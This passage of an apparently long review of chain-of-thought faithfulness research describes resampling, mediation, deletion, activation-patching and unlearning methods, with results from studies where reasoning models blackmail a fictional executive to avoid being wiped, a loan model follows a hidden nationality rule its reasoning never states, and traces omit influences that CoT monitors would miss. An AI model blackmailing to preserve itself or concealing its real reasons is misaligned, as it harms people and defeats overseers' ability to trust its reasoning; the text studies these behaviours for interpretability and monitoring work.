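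*Thought Anchors* gives an example of an effect that resampling can detect. A model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had to work out how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It began by reasoning that each of the five digits takes four bits, which makes 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 0110 in binary and the leading zero doesn't count. Over sentences 6 to 12, fewer and fewer continuations reached the correct answer. In sentence 13, the model decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the success rate jumped. Forcing an immediate answer after sentence 13 would have missed that increase.

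The same pattern held across the model's traces for ten hard math problems. Calculations seemed to matter most under forced answering, while sentences that made plans or expressed uncertainty mattered most under resampling, apparently because a plan often determines which calculations follow.

### A randomized comparison, within limits

Unlike editing, resampling assigns sentence i by chance, much as a coin toss assigns patients to a drug or a placebo. Both groups of runs share the text before that sentence, and everything the model has computed by then follows from that text, so the runs do not differ until sentence i is sampled. If the answers differ by more than sampling noise, the sentence, or what it led the model to write, caused the difference. The model also wrote all of the reasoning itself, so the result describes something that could happen in ordinary use.

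But resampling changes whole sentences, so it doesn't isolate the effect of any one thing a sentence expresses. A sentence that expresses doubt may also mention a new fact, change the tone or end a line of thought. The comparison supports the claim that the sentence changed the outcome. To support the claim that its doubt did so, researchers would need to test several doubtful sentences that differ in other ways.

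The method also works poorly for sentences the model nearly always writes. In the Huhulian problem, the 24 percent comes from the question, so nearly every continuation would presumably repeat it and step 3 would discard them. If only ten of the 100 continuations remained and four chose the action, the estimate of 40 percent would have a standard error of about 15 percentage points. *Thought Anchors* warns that its estimates become unreliable with around this few continuations. It also found that calculations were less likely than plans or expressions of uncertainty to change meaning when resampled.

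The model's answer may still depend completely on the 24 percent. Resampling measures the influence of steps the model could have written differently, but it would write this number almost every time. Testing the dependence would require replacing the number with a false one, which is an unnatural input, like giving x₁ and x₂ different values when they always agree in the data.

The measured effect also depends on the similarity threshold. *Thought Anchors* set it at 0.8, the median similarity between original and resampled sentences, so about half of the pairs counted as different regardless of how many really were. A higher threshold would count paraphrases as different sentences and dilute the measured effect, while a lower one would leave fewer and more unusual runs. Embeddings may also miss the difference that matters, since "the result is 0.072" and "the result is 0.062" share nearly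 all their words. A ranking of sentences is more convincing if it stays much the same with different thresholds and embedding models.

### Ideas that come back

When sentence 12 is resampled, the model may drop the idea there but return to it at sentence 20. Sentence 12 then looks unimportant even if its idea was essential, for the same reason that self-repair can hide the importance of an attention head. Macar and colleagues address this by resampling repeatedly. If sentence 12 is "My primary goal is survival," they resample from there and search the new text for the closest match. If the closest match is sentence 20 and it is similar enough, they resample again from sentence 20. The idea's resilience is the number of times it reappears before resampling removes it. In this example, the resilience would be 1 if the idea did not reappear after the second resampling.

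They then defined a stricter measure, counterfactual++ importance. It uses the same formula, but p′ includes only the runs in which nothing similar to Sᵢ appears at position i or later.

Macar and colleagues applied both measures to a scenario in which a model called Alex handles email for an invented consulting firm. The emails show that Kyle Johnson, the chief technology officer, will wipe Alex at 5 p.m. and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose the affair. The researchers tested four open reasoning models: two Qwen models, the Llama-based Nemotron Ultra, and DeepSeek-R1. For each, they took 20 traces that led to blackmail and sampled 100 continuations per sentence. Another model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from acceptance to explicit blackmail.

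Statements about self-preservation were the easiest to remove in all four models, with a resilience of roughly 1 to 4. Their counterfactual++ importance was only 0.001 to 0.003 nats. If two outcomes were equally likely, that would be a change of two to four percentage points in their probabilities. Plans scored higher, but all sentence types scored about the same on ordinary counterfactual importance, so the conclusion that plans matter more depends on the stricter measure.

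That measure gives up part of the randomization. Whether an idea returns is something that happens after the intervention, and it may depend on where the run is already heading. Imagine that 60% of runs end in blackmail with a certain plan in place, and that these are the 100 runs after its removal:

| | The plan returns | The plan stays away | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | 50 | 10 | 60 |
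| No blackmail | 10 | 30 | 40 |

With the sentence removed, 60% of the runs still end in blackmail, so removing it had no effect. But among the 40 runs in which the plan does not reappear, only 10 (25%) end in blackmail, and the importance comes to 0.25 nats. The plan might cause blackmail wherever it appears, or a model already likely to blackmail might tend to write the plan down, and we can't tell which from the table.

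The problem is worst for the sentences that scored highest. One was a plan to send Kyle an email making clear that his affair would come out. Runs that end in blackmail almost always contain a similar idea, so removing every run that mentions it removes most of the blackmail. It would be better to resample only the sentence where the idea returns and then let the run continue, however it ends. The repeated resampling partly does this, but the stricter measure still leaves out runs in which resampling never removed the idea.

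The result for self-preservation is better supported because it doesn't rest on that measure alone. When Macar and colleagues inserted statements about survival into the traces, the blackmail rate hardly changed, whether the statements came from resampling or from elsewhere. This is good evidence that the statements had little effect, but weaker evidence about the motive, since the emails about the 5 p.m. wipe were still in the prompt and the model could act on them without saying it wanted to survive. The researchers call the result a null finding and do not regard it as definitive.

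### Four sources for the same kind of sentence

Macar and colleagues also compared on-policy and off-policy text directly. They inserted sentences that might discourage the model from exposing someone's private information, in the blackmail scenario and in a related one about whistleblowing. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, considered consequences, suggested alternatives, called for a pause or questioned the approach. They came from four sources:

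- The researchers wrote them by hand.
- They came from another model's traces.
- They came from the same model's traces, but from a different context.
- The model wrote them at the point of insertion. The researchers sampled a batch of candidates there and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

Sentences from the first three sources mostly barely changed the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had much larger effects, and in some cases the behavior disappeared. The main test used the five most important positions in each trace, but the pattern was similar at random positions.

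Every original trace had ended in blackmail, so any fresh text might have led to less of it. Resampling the sentences about self-preservation had almost no effect, which largely resolves this concern.

The immediate effects were much more alike. Another part of the analysis looked at the 128 characters on either side of each insertion and judged whether the model ignored the sentence, acknowledged it without changing course, or changed its plan. The table leaves out the acknowledgments, and all figures are percentages:

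| Source | Blackmail: ignored | Blackmail: plan changed | Whistleblowing: ignored | Whistleblowing: plan changed | Math: ignored | Math: plan changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5 | 64.7 | 14.0 | 78.5 | 9.2 | 64.7 |
| Another model | 26.1 | 64.2 | 25.7 | 70.5 | 24.2 | 49.9 |
| Same model, other context | 27.6 | 62.0 | 17.8 | 77.8 | 22.5 | 48.6 |
| Resampled | 11.4 | 67.4 | 7.1 | 87.4 | 32.3 | 55.1 |

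In the blackmail scenario, resampled sentences changed the plan in 67.4% of cases, compared with 62.0% to 64.7% for the rest. This difference is small relative to the gap in outcomes. The 128-character window holds only a sentence or two, so it also includes changes of plan that the model soon abandons. The models probably made such temporary changes after off-policy sentences and then returned to their original plan.

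In math, by contrast, handwritten sentences changed the plan most often, and the model ignored resampled ones most often. Macar and colleagues suggest that corrections in math depend less on context. But resampled sentences had the highest average on a separate scale of how much the text changed (3.84 out of 5, compared with 3.49 to 3.59). The math results are therefore mixed, and they don't support a general rule that on-policy text has larger effects.

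### Foreign or just irrelevant?

In slides for a 2026 talk, Macar and colleagues say that off-policy text triggers error correction because the model treats it as "not me" or "not relevant". The experiment gives some evidence about which explanation is right. A sentence that the same model wrote in another context is the model's own text but doesn't fit its new surroundings. If authorship were the main problem, such sentences should have had clearly larger effects than sentences from another model. They did only for immediate changes in the whistleblowing scenario, and both kinds of sentence had little effect on outcomes. Wang and colleagues' experiments also support the "not relevant" explanation, since a foreign style mainly affected whether Claude models noticed inserted text, not whether they resisted it.

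The resampled sentences were more relevant. In one trace, the model raised the possibility that Kyle's lover had his passcode, and the resampled sentence was "However, that's speculative." A typical sentence from another model was "But I'm not sure", which would fit almost anywhere. A person who read the trace and wrote a specific objection might do just as well as the model. Macar and colleagues came closer to this by having an AI agent compose sentences while it could see the probability the model assigned to them. These still had less effect than resampled sentences, so making the text probable was not enough to match resampling. It is unclear which other property of the resampled text gave it the advantage.

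Resampling also often fails to produce rare content. If 1% of the model's continuations from a given position express doubt, a batch of 100 candidates has only a 63% chance of containing one that does. At 0.1%, the chance is below 10%. Resampling therefore succeeds mostly where the model was already fairly close to doubting, which may be where doubt has the most effect. Handwritten text can be inserted anywhere, including places where nothing would change the model's mind. A fair comparison would insert all four kinds of sentence only at positions where resampling had produced a good match.

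This also means the boundary between on-policy and off-policy text isn't sharp. A sentence that the model would write once in 10,000 attempts is technically on-policy, but it may cause nearly as large a distribution shift as a sentence someone else wrote.

### When fixed text worked better

Steering experiments, which aim to control what a model does, have produced the opposite ranking. They tested three ways of editing a model's reasoning as the model wrote it, in five settings that included blackmail, reward hacking and requests for harmful help. The first method replaced listed phrases, such as "I should refuse", with fixed text, such as "I will comply". The second inserted the same fixed text at random places, about once in every tenth of the trace. The third, the on-policy method, cut the trace at a listed phrase and regenerated from there up to ten times, until the phrase was gone.

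Random insertion generally worked best, and regeneration had little effect in any of the five settings. On a request about insurance fraud, DeepSeek-R1 went back to refusing after one replacement but complied after two.

"On-policy resampling" refers to different procedures in the steering experiments and in Macar and colleagues' work, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The steering experiments used it to avoid certain words, which left the model free to express the same intention with different ones. The word lists were evidently too narrow, since in 83% of 30 failures of the replacement method on harmful requests, the model refused in words that weren't on the list. Macar and colleagues instead selected sentences with a particular new meaning. Their off-policy sentences were also single, mild remarks, whereas the steering text was blunt and could appear many times in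 one trace.

So off-policy text is not always weak, as Hao and colleagues' hints about Einstein had already shown. This matters for anyone who wants to control a model, but it does little to show which method better tests causal use, because a larger effect is not evidence of a more accurate measurement. The same caution applies to Macar and colleagues' result. The case for on-policy text is that it keeps the model in ordinary conditions, and that case would be just as strong if resampled sentences had smaller effects.

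### What it costs

Resampling takes a lot of compute. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues used about a million tokens for each response they analyzed, which cost roughly $2 with GPT-3.5, and those responses were short. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. If each continuation is about as long as the text it replaces, generating 100 continuations for every sentence takes about 30 million tokens per trace.

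Fewer continuations make the results noisier. If the true rate of some answer is 50%, an estimate from 30 runs has a standard error of 9 percentage points, and one from 100 runs has a standard error of 5. An experimenter who scans 144 sentences will find several large jumps in the estimated rate between neighboring sentences by chance.

Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Forking Fast*, examined how much of the apparent movement is sampling noise. They resampled two small models on 100 multiple-choice questions, using 200 continuations at each step and 1.77 billion tokens in total. For two questions they used up to 1,000 continuations. With 20 continuations, the distribution of answers seemed to jump around constantly. With 1,000, it was nearly flat except for sudden changes at a few points. The error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of continuations, as it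 should if the fluctuations come from sampling. So some turning points are real, but most of the small fluctuations in a lightly sampled trace are noise.

They used this to reduce the amount of sampling needed. Their program looks for sudden changes, divides the trace there, and averages neighboring positions within each part. When they resampled every fourth token, smoothing made 30 continuations about as accurate as 100. But at the largest changes, which researchers most want to find, the smoothed estimates were slightly worse than the raw ones. Resampling every sixteenth token instead of every fourth more than doubled the error around turning points.

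Another way to reduce computation is to spread the sampling over many traces. Macar and colleagues did this with Qwen3-8B as it decided whether to interview job candidates. For each version of each résumé, they generated 500 traces, continued each one only once from every sentence, and grouped similar sentences. One continuation per sentence is too few for a reliable estimate from a single trace, but pooling the traces gives reliable estimates for common types of sentence. For one résumé, sentences like "But the question is whether he should be interviewed" raised the chance of an interview by 7.5 percentage points. For another, noting that the candidate was bilingual lowered it by 5.9 points.

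In the same data, correlation would have been a misleading measure of causal effect. The sentence "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a rejection 99% of the time, but its causal effect was tiny because the earlier reasoning had already determined the answer.

### A cheaper method that deletes text

AttriCoT, the method in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), scores sentences without generating any new text. It deletes one sentence from the question or the trace and measures the probability the model assigns to each later sentence in the original text. It then fits a linear model in which every earlier sentence adds a fixed amount to the log-probability of a later one. In the basic version, which deletes one sentence at a time, the fitted amount is the drop in log-probability that the deletion causes, apart from an optional penalty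 that shrinks small values. If a later sentence has an average log-probability of −0.5 per token with the earlier sentence in place and −0.8 without it, the earlier sentence scores 0.3.

This takes one forward pass per deleted sentence. For a trace of 144 sentences and a short question, the model would process about 600,000 tokens and generate none, compared with 30 million generated tokens for resampling.

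To check the scores, Wei and colleagues deleted the top-ranked sentences together, up to a fifth of the preceding text, and measured how far the log-probability of the later sentence fell. They tested four reasoning models on five sets of problems. Deleting the sentences AttriCoT ranked highest nearly always caused a larger fall than deleting those picked by a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, and a much larger one than deleting those a language model ranked highest when asked. On school math problems with a Llama-based model, AttriCoT scored 231, masking scored 196, and the language-model rankings scored at most 136.

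This doesn't show whether on-policy text is better, because Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling. Their check also uses the same operation as AttriCoT, deleting sentences and measuring log-probability. That is a natural way to find the sentences whose deletion lowers log-probability, but every resulting trace has gaps that the model would not have left. If a gap disturbs the model, the disturbance raises both the score and the result of the check.

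AttriCoT also measures something narrower, since it keeps the later text fixed. In the problem about binary digits, sentence 13 changed the outcome by sending the model toward a decimal conversion. If we delete that sentence but keep the conversion, most of the later sentences may remain nearly as probable, because the model can still follow the conversion step by step. The decision that did most to produce the right answer could therefore get a low score. Conversely, a sentence could score highly because the next one repeats its wording, even if the model would have reached the same answer without either.

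A researcher with limited computing power might still use AttriCoT to choose which sentences to resample. Macar and colleagues recommend concentrating the sampling on selected positions. But sentence 13 shows that choosing them by deletion alone is risky, so the selection should also include some low-scoring sentences that state plans or change direction.

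## Can a chain of thought carry an influence it never mentions?

Resampling can show that a sentence changed the answer, but something in the prompt may have led the model to write that sentence. Suppose a multiple-choice question comes with the remark "A professor thinks the answer is B." The model reasons about the question at length, never mentions the professor, and answers B. The model could have drawn on the remark directly when it gave its final answer, or the remark could have biased the reasoning, which then led to B. The second route is called mediation, because the remark influences the answer through the reasoning.

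Experimenters can separate a hint's direct effect on the answer from its effect through the reasoning trace because they control both the prompt and the trace. They can take a trace the model wrote with the hint in view and place it after the same question without the hint, or take a trace written without the hint and place it after the question with the hint.

### Total, direct and indirect effects

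Suppose the model answers B at these rates:

| | Trace written without the hint | Trace written with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 10% | 40% |
| Prompt with the hint | 25% | 50% |

With P(prompt, trace) for the rate in each cell, the standard definitions are

total effect = P(hint, hinted trace) − P(no hint, unhinted trace) = 50 − 10 = 40

indirect effect = P(no hint, hinted trace) − P(no hint, unhinted trace) = 40 − 10 = 30

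direct effect = P(hint, unhinted trace) − P(no hint, unhinted trace) = 25 − 10 = 15

So 30 of the 40 points pass through the trace, and the hint adds the other 10 once the hinted trace is in place. The direct effect is 15 rather than 10 because it is measured with the unhinted trace, and the hint adds more when the trace doesn't already point to B. The direct and indirect effects therefore sum to 45, more than the total effect of 40. If the experimenter had left the hint in the prompt and swapped only the traces, the trace would have accounted for 50 − 25 = 25 points. Both 30 and 25 are legitimate measures of how much the trace mediates, so a report should specify which prompt stayed fixed.

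The division also rests on some assumptions. The transplanted traces have to be a fair sample of those the hint produces, because traces picked for ending in B will push the 40% higher. They must not repeat the hint, or the transplant will carry the professor's opinion along with the reasoning. And the model has to treat the mixed pair of prompt and trace much as it treats an ordinary one, although it might never have written that trace for that prompt. Hidden factors that affect both the mediator and the outcome, a common concern in studies of people, are mostly not a problem here, because the experimenter sets the trace and the model has no other memory of how it was produced.

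Mediation doesn't show when the answer was determined. The hint might settle the answer inside the model before it writes a word. If the model then wrote reasoning to fit that answer and copied its conclusion from the reasoning, the hint's whole effect would still pass through the trace.

### Transplanted traces

Macar and colleagues used this method on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They gave it questions from MMLU, a general knowledge exam, with and without a hint in which a professor endorsed a wrong option, and sampled 100 answers to each version. They kept 40 questions for which the hint made the model choose the wrong option more often, by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they hand-picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then cut the trace off after each sentence, placed each partial trace after the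 question without the hint, and had the model finish it 100 times.

The more of the trace Macar and colleagues transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually, with no single sentence responsible, and the unhinted model didn't immediately reject the biased reasoning. They call this "nudged reasoning" and think the hint slightly shifts many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider, and the shifts accumulate.

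The way the traces were chosen makes the curves hard to interpret. Suppose the model answers B in 10% of runs without a hint. If we cut all of its unhinted traces at sentence 20 and continue each one, 10% will still end in B on average, since the model is only finishing its own runs. But if we continue only the traces that originally ended in B, the share of continuations ending in B must rise from 10% when we cut at the start to nearly 100% when we cut near the end. Selecting traces that ended in B would therefore produce a rising curve even if no hint had influenced them, and the rise could easily be gradual.

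Transplanting a random sample of hinted traces, including those in which the model didn't follow the hint, would solve this. The average rise above 10% would be the indirect effect. One could also compare the traces that don't mention the hint with traces produced without the hint that reached the same wrong answer.

A different result avoids the selection problem because it covers all the traces. The word "Wait" appeared 30% less often when the prompt contained a hint. So the hint changed the reasoning, and the change plausibly matters because the model often checks its work right after writing "Wait". The count doesn't show how much this change affected the answers.

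Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, repeated the transplant with the same model on 40 silent traces. Half came from prompts that merely asserted that a wrong option was correct, and half from prompts with a fabricated clinical claim supporting that option. The transplanted traces led to the wrong answer at least half the time starting at a median of 35% of their length with the fabricated claim, compared with 72% with the bare assertion.

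Both sets went through the same selection, so selection alone can't easily explain the gap. A false clinical finding plausibly enters the reasoning early because, unlike a bare answer, it gives the model something to reason with. But Linzmayer and Elhadad acknowledge that they had no matching traces from clean prompts. The late rise after a bare assertion may just reflect when this model usually commits to an answer. Silent traces were also unusual in their data, since 81% to 98% of the traces they could read mentioned the misleading text.

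*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a result that is consistent with a diffuse influence. On 100 questions, 58% of responses contained at least one consequential reasoning step when the prompt had no hint, compared with 15% when the prompt included a hint. Another possible explanation is that the hint, while it remains in the prompt, can lead the model back to the same answer whatever happens at any one step.

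### Names on a résumé

Experimenters who add a hint know which influence to look for, but a candidate's name can also influence a model's decision without the trace mentioning it. In the résumé study by Macar and colleagues, Qwen3-8B decided whom to interview. The researchers put each résumé under four names, stereotypically associated with Black women, white women, Black men and white men. They kept eight prompts on which the model's answers varied, and compared Black women with white men, the pair with the largest difference in decisions.

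The resampling had already estimated how much each kind of sentence raised or lowered the chance of an interview. The kinds that raised it tended to appear more often when the candidate had a Black woman's name. The correlation was weak (0.25), but it matched the direction of the bias that earlier work had found in such decisions.

The researchers used a regression to estimate how much of the bias passed through the trace. It predicted each decision from the candidate's group and from which of 16 kinds of sentence the trace contained. For example, if a 10-point gap between two groups shrinks to 2 points once the regression accounts for the sentences, then 80% of the gap is counted as mediated by the trace. The mediated share averaged 77.5% over the eight résumés, and mediation was statistically significant for five.

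This is weaker evidence than a transplant because nobody intervened on the sentences. A regression attributes part of the gap to any sentence that correlates with the decision, whether or not the sentence contributed to it. A few sentences that only announce the decision, like "Therefore, the answer is no", could account for most of the gap in the regression. Moving traces from one name to the other would test the 77.5% figure directly. Macar and colleagues offer the figure only as an overall estimate and rely on resampling for the effects of particular sentences.

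### A loan model that never mentions nationality

The influence was fairly small in both of those studies. In *Do models say what they learn?*, Arditi and colleagues (2025) created one that determined almost every answer. They trained the chat model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to assess loan applications. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, job, nationality, income and expenses. The instructions asked the model to judge whether they were likely to repay, write a step-by-step analysis, and then recommend "approve" or "reject".

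The training method was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt and reinforces the better ones. A response could earn up to 0.5 points for using the right format, 0.5 for giving one of the two valid answers, and 2 for the correct answer. The correct answer was always to approve Canadians and reject Americans. No reward depended on the analysis's claims about the applicant.

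The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps and followed it in 99.5% of 2,000 new cases. It never gave nationality as a reason. The word "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its responses, about as often as before training (42.8%), and mostly in a recap of the application.

The reasoning still changed with nationality. One pair of applications described a 65-year-old man whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. The model described the deficit as "not significant enough to be a major concern" when he was Canadian, but treated it as a sign of financial strain and a high risk of default when he was American.

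To test whether nationality affected the recommendations through the trace or directly through the prompt, the researchers collected 1,200 responses whose traces didn't mention it. They changed "Canadian" to "American" in the prompt, or the reverse, left the trace unchanged, and had the model write a new recommendation. Every recommendation would stay the same if nationality acted only through the trace, and nearly all would change if it acted only through the prompt. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same.

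One of the researchers later reported two variations in the comments below the post:

| Text kept after the change of nationality | What the model wrote next | Recommendations unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| The whole trace, marked as finished | The recommendation | About 85% |
| The whole trace, left open | More reasoning if it chose to, then the recommendation | 75% |
| The first half of the trace | The rest of the reasoning, then the recommendation | About 37% |

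Only the first row isolates the direct effect of nationality. In the other two, the model could write new reasoning with the new nationality in its context, so nationality could also act through that text. In one case, the model had finished an unfavorable analysis, then added a sentence about the applicant's relatively high income and switched from rejection to approval. The falling numbers therefore don't mean that the trace mediated less in the later rows.

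The 85% may also be weak evidence about the reasoning. Two other commenters pointed out that the traces often end with something close to a verdict, such as that the applicant is "likely to repay the loan on time". A model that bases its recommendation on that sentence will rarely change the recommendation, whatever the rest of the trace contains. For this reason, one of these commenters suggested testing smaller parts of the trace. The experimenters could, for example, delete the closing assessment and immediately ask for a recommendation.

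### The dispute over the frozen traces

A critic in the comments accepted the numbers but thought they proved much less than they seemed to. The critic argued that the model decides from the nationality before it writes anything, then writes a trace to justify the decision. At the end, it uses that justification as a shortcut because this is easier than ignoring a page of text to find one word in the prompt. The justification and the nationality always agreed during training, so nothing discouraged the shortcut. The critic called the ablation "unnatural and out of distribution" and predicted that longer training, or training with more noise, would teach the model to use only the nationality. The critic also warned against relying on the result in other settings, where researchers might swap a larger model's traces, see no change in its behavior, and wrongly conclude that it had no hidden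 reasons.

The researcher agreed with much of this, including that the trace stores the decision, but replied that the aim was to see what a model learns in this kind of training. The model could have learned to ignore its trace but didn't. The critic answered that the reliance was "fragile and temporary", an accident of where training stopped.

A follow-up post, *Vestigial reasoning in RL* (2025), adds an experiment that bears on the critic's first claim. When the same model had to give a recommendation with no trace, it followed the nationality rule 73.6% of the time, and 81.3% of the time with instructions that no longer asked for reasoning. Guessing would give 50%. The post concludes that the reasoning is largely a leftover from training, and gives the unfamiliar format as the reason for the drop from 99.5%.

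These numbers also give another estimate of the direct effect. With equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, following the rule 73.6% of the time means that nationality moves the approval rate by 47 points (2 × 73.6 − 100), and 81.3% means 63 points. With a finished trace in place, changing the nationality moved the rate by only about 15 points. The direct effect therefore depends heavily on the baseline for the trace. The model could often follow the rule without its trace, but it usually followed the trace when the trace and the prompt disagreed.

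The data settle some of the dispute by showing that text can carry the influence of nationality without mentioning it, and that this model, as trained, mostly follows the text when text and prompt conflict. The critic is right that the conflict is unnatural, but the test needs an unnatural pair, as it did with x₁ and x₂, because the trace and the nationality nearly always agree in ordinary runs.

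The model can answer in many cases without a reasoning trace, which is consistent with it deciding first and then writing reasoning to justify its answer. But the data can't show that the early answer caused the reasoning. Testing this would require changing the model's internal state before it starts to write and seeing whether the reasoning changes.

The prediction about longer training is also open, but it would be easy to test by continuing the run and repeating the swap at intervals. I expect little change without added noise, because a model that is already right 99.5% of the time gets almost no signal to change. Results from one small model on a task that needs no reasoning are also weak evidence about larger models on hard problems.

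### Influences on answers that need reasoning

The critic's explanation requires the model to know its answer in advance. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, looked for unmentioned influences where that was unlikely. In one task, Qwen3-8B had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's record. The researchers deleted one item from the record, such as the patient's sex, and compared how often the model reached the correct diagnosis with and without it. From this they calculated

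R = (rate with the item − rate without it) / rate with the item

If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex in the record and 40% without it, R is 20%. Under the paper's assumptions, the patient's sex must have contributed to at least a fifth of the correct answers.

The researchers focused on cases where the model gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% when it had to answer without a reasoning trace. In these cases, R averaged at least 19% for the patient's sex and 24% for an entry called "query on thyroxine". The traces almost never used either item in the reasoning. Some only restated the item in a list, which the researchers didn't count as disclosure.

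To measure the direct effect, they took traces written without the item and found the earliest point after which the model, if interrupted, would always give the same answer. They then added the item to the prompt, kept the trace and its stored activations fixed, and asked the model for its answer. The direct effect was about 7% of the total effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry, so most of the influence must have entered while the model was writing the trace.

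This is better evidence of biased reasoning than the loan experiment, because the model couldn't simply have worked out the diagnosis and then justified it, though it could still have leaned toward one group of conditions from the start. The direct effect may also be small because the researchers add the item just after the model has settled on an answer, when one more fact may be unlikely to change it.

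### Does omitting a hint make a trace unfaithful?

Many studies add a hint to the prompt, keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer, and label a trace unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that this confuses incomplete traces with unfaithful ones. Any readable account of a model's computation has to leave things out, so a trace might accurately describe part of the process but omit the hint.

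The experiments used three kinds of hint: a professor's opinion, an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and black squares marking an option. In three models with three to eight billion parameters, the usual labeling method classed at least 80% of the relevant traces as unfaithful. Other tests, including one that makes a model unlearn single reasoning steps, often classed the same traces as faithful.

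Zaman and Srivastava argue that the model will often mention the hint if it gets enough attempts. When the hint was the professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 traces from Gemma 3 4B mentioned it was close to 90%. But a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its traces would do so at least once in 16 attempts about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶). Zaman and Srivastava say the steady rise with more attempts doesn't fit a model that is only occasionally faithful, but the chance of at least one mention would rise for such a model too. Extra attempts hardly increased the chance that these models mentioned the metadata or the black squares, which is more informative because it shows that what gets left out depends on the kind of hint.

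Their mediation analysis is more relevant. It applied the formulas above to the probability the model assigned to the hinted answer, to measure the direct and indirect effects. For the professor's opinion, the indirect effect was reliably above zero in all three small models on all three sets of questions, and neither effect was consistently larger. Most of the metadata's effect was direct, while most of the black squares' effect was indirect. Hinted traces also worked partly by making the other options less likely.

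In the larger Qwen3-32B, by contrast, the metadata hint had a negative indirect effect, meaning that moving the hinted trace to a clean prompt made the hinted answer less likely. The model's traces evidently did not carry that hint to the answer. Whether a trace carries an influence it never mentions therefore has to be tested for each model and each kind of hint.

The positive results show that the text affects the answer. Zaman and Srivastava take them as evidence that these traces are more than after-the-fact rationalizations, but a trace that contains its own conclusion would have a positive indirect effect even if the model had chosen that conclusion first, as in the loan dispute. Zaman and Srivastava also give examples in which the hinted reasoning distorts the question. In one, it turns a question about an electrical path into one about a physical path that has to stay clear.

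They are right in their narrower claim that failing to mention a hint doesn't prove a trace unfaithful. An omission matters more when it would lead a reader to the wrong prediction. Someone who read the loan model's analysis of the American applicant would expect a smaller deficit to help him, but it is a Canadian passport that would almost certainly have changed the outcome.

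## Do tests that change the network agree with tests that edit the text?

Experimenters can rewrite a line of a trace without changing the network. They can also leave the text alone and change the weights that hold a fact, the activations at the trace's tokens, or single concepts within an activation. If both kinds of test measured how much a model relies on a reasoning step, they should agree about the same step.

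The two kinds of test disagreed in *Schrödinger’s CoT* (Kang, Musker and colleagues, 2026), which studied how GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, adds three-digit numbers. For 111 + 435, the model's trace goes 111 + 400 = 511, then 511 + 30 = 541, then 541 + 5 = 546. The researchers wrote out 256 traces in this fixed format, changed one number, such as the 511 in the second sum to 611, and looked at the next number the model wrote. Averaged over five steps, it matched the altered number only 39.3% of the time.

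Kang and colleagues then made the same kind of change to the activations, one layer at a time. For the second sum, patches in layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while earlier and later patches mostly left the original. They suggest that the early layers check the trace for inconsistencies. On this account, the model detects a text edit and finds the answer another way, but a patch in the middle layers comes after the check. If so, the text edit understates how much the model normally relies on the step. The model can detect such edits. When the researchers let it continue writing, it openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 hand-labeled traces.

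The middle-layer patch isn't neutral either, because in normal use an input of 511 is never replaced by 611 ten layers later. Kang and colleagues also read too much into some unchanged answers. When they altered the 546 that the model only had to copy, it still wrote the original total about half the time. They infer that it had determined the answer independently of the trace, but the trace still contained "541 + 5", so the model could have redone the sum.

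### Unlearning a reasoning step

Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, change the weights. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The model answers a multiple-choice question with a trace, which the researchers split into sentences.
2. They train the model for five rounds to make the content words of one sentence less probable. The training changes only one weight matrix in each MLP, where earlier work had located stored facts. It also penalizes changes to the model's predictions on four sentences from other traces.
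3. They ask the question again, this time without any trace, and check whether the answer has changed.
4. They return to the original weights and repeat this for the next sentence. The trace counts as faithful if unlearning any one sentence changes the answer.

Training a model to unlearn a sentence may also damage its other knowledge, so its answer could change for an unrelated reason. Tutek and colleagues therefore ran three checks on four models with three to eight billion parameters. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by 19% to 72% on average, depending on the model and the set of questions. It changed 0.5% to 5.2% of the answers to 20 other questions from the same set, and changed accuracy on a general knowledge exam by at most 0.3 points.

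Unlearning changed the answer for 22% to 71% of the traces, and inserting a mistake into the text changed it for 16% to 65%. Unlearning had the higher rate in 12 of 16 comparisons. Tutek and colleagues conclude that text edits may underestimate faithfulness.

Small side effects can still add up, because a trace counts as changed if unlearning any one of its sentences changes the answer. For Mistral on a set of science questions, unlearning one sentence changed 3.6% of the answers to unrelated questions. The traces averaged about five sentences, so the chance of at least one accidental change per trace could be as high as 1 − 0.964⁵, or 17%, if the accidents were independent. Unlearning changed the answer for 40% of Mistral's traces, and inserting mistakes changed it for 32%, so accidents could explain the gap. They can't explain the gap for Llama 3 8B on the same questions, where the rates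 were 40% and 16% and accidents would add at most 8%.

The checks also use questions other than the one being tested, so they can't detect damage limited to that question. Unlearning an irrelevant sentence about the same topic would be a closer control.

Stronger unlearning correlated with more changed answers (0.935). Tutek and colleagues take this as a sign that the traces are generally faithful. But they also say that stronger unlearning damages the model, and damage would produce the same correlation. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another way to reach the answer, or the trace may have been unfaithful. They therefore treat their score as a lower bound.

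### Knowledge in the weights and words in the trace

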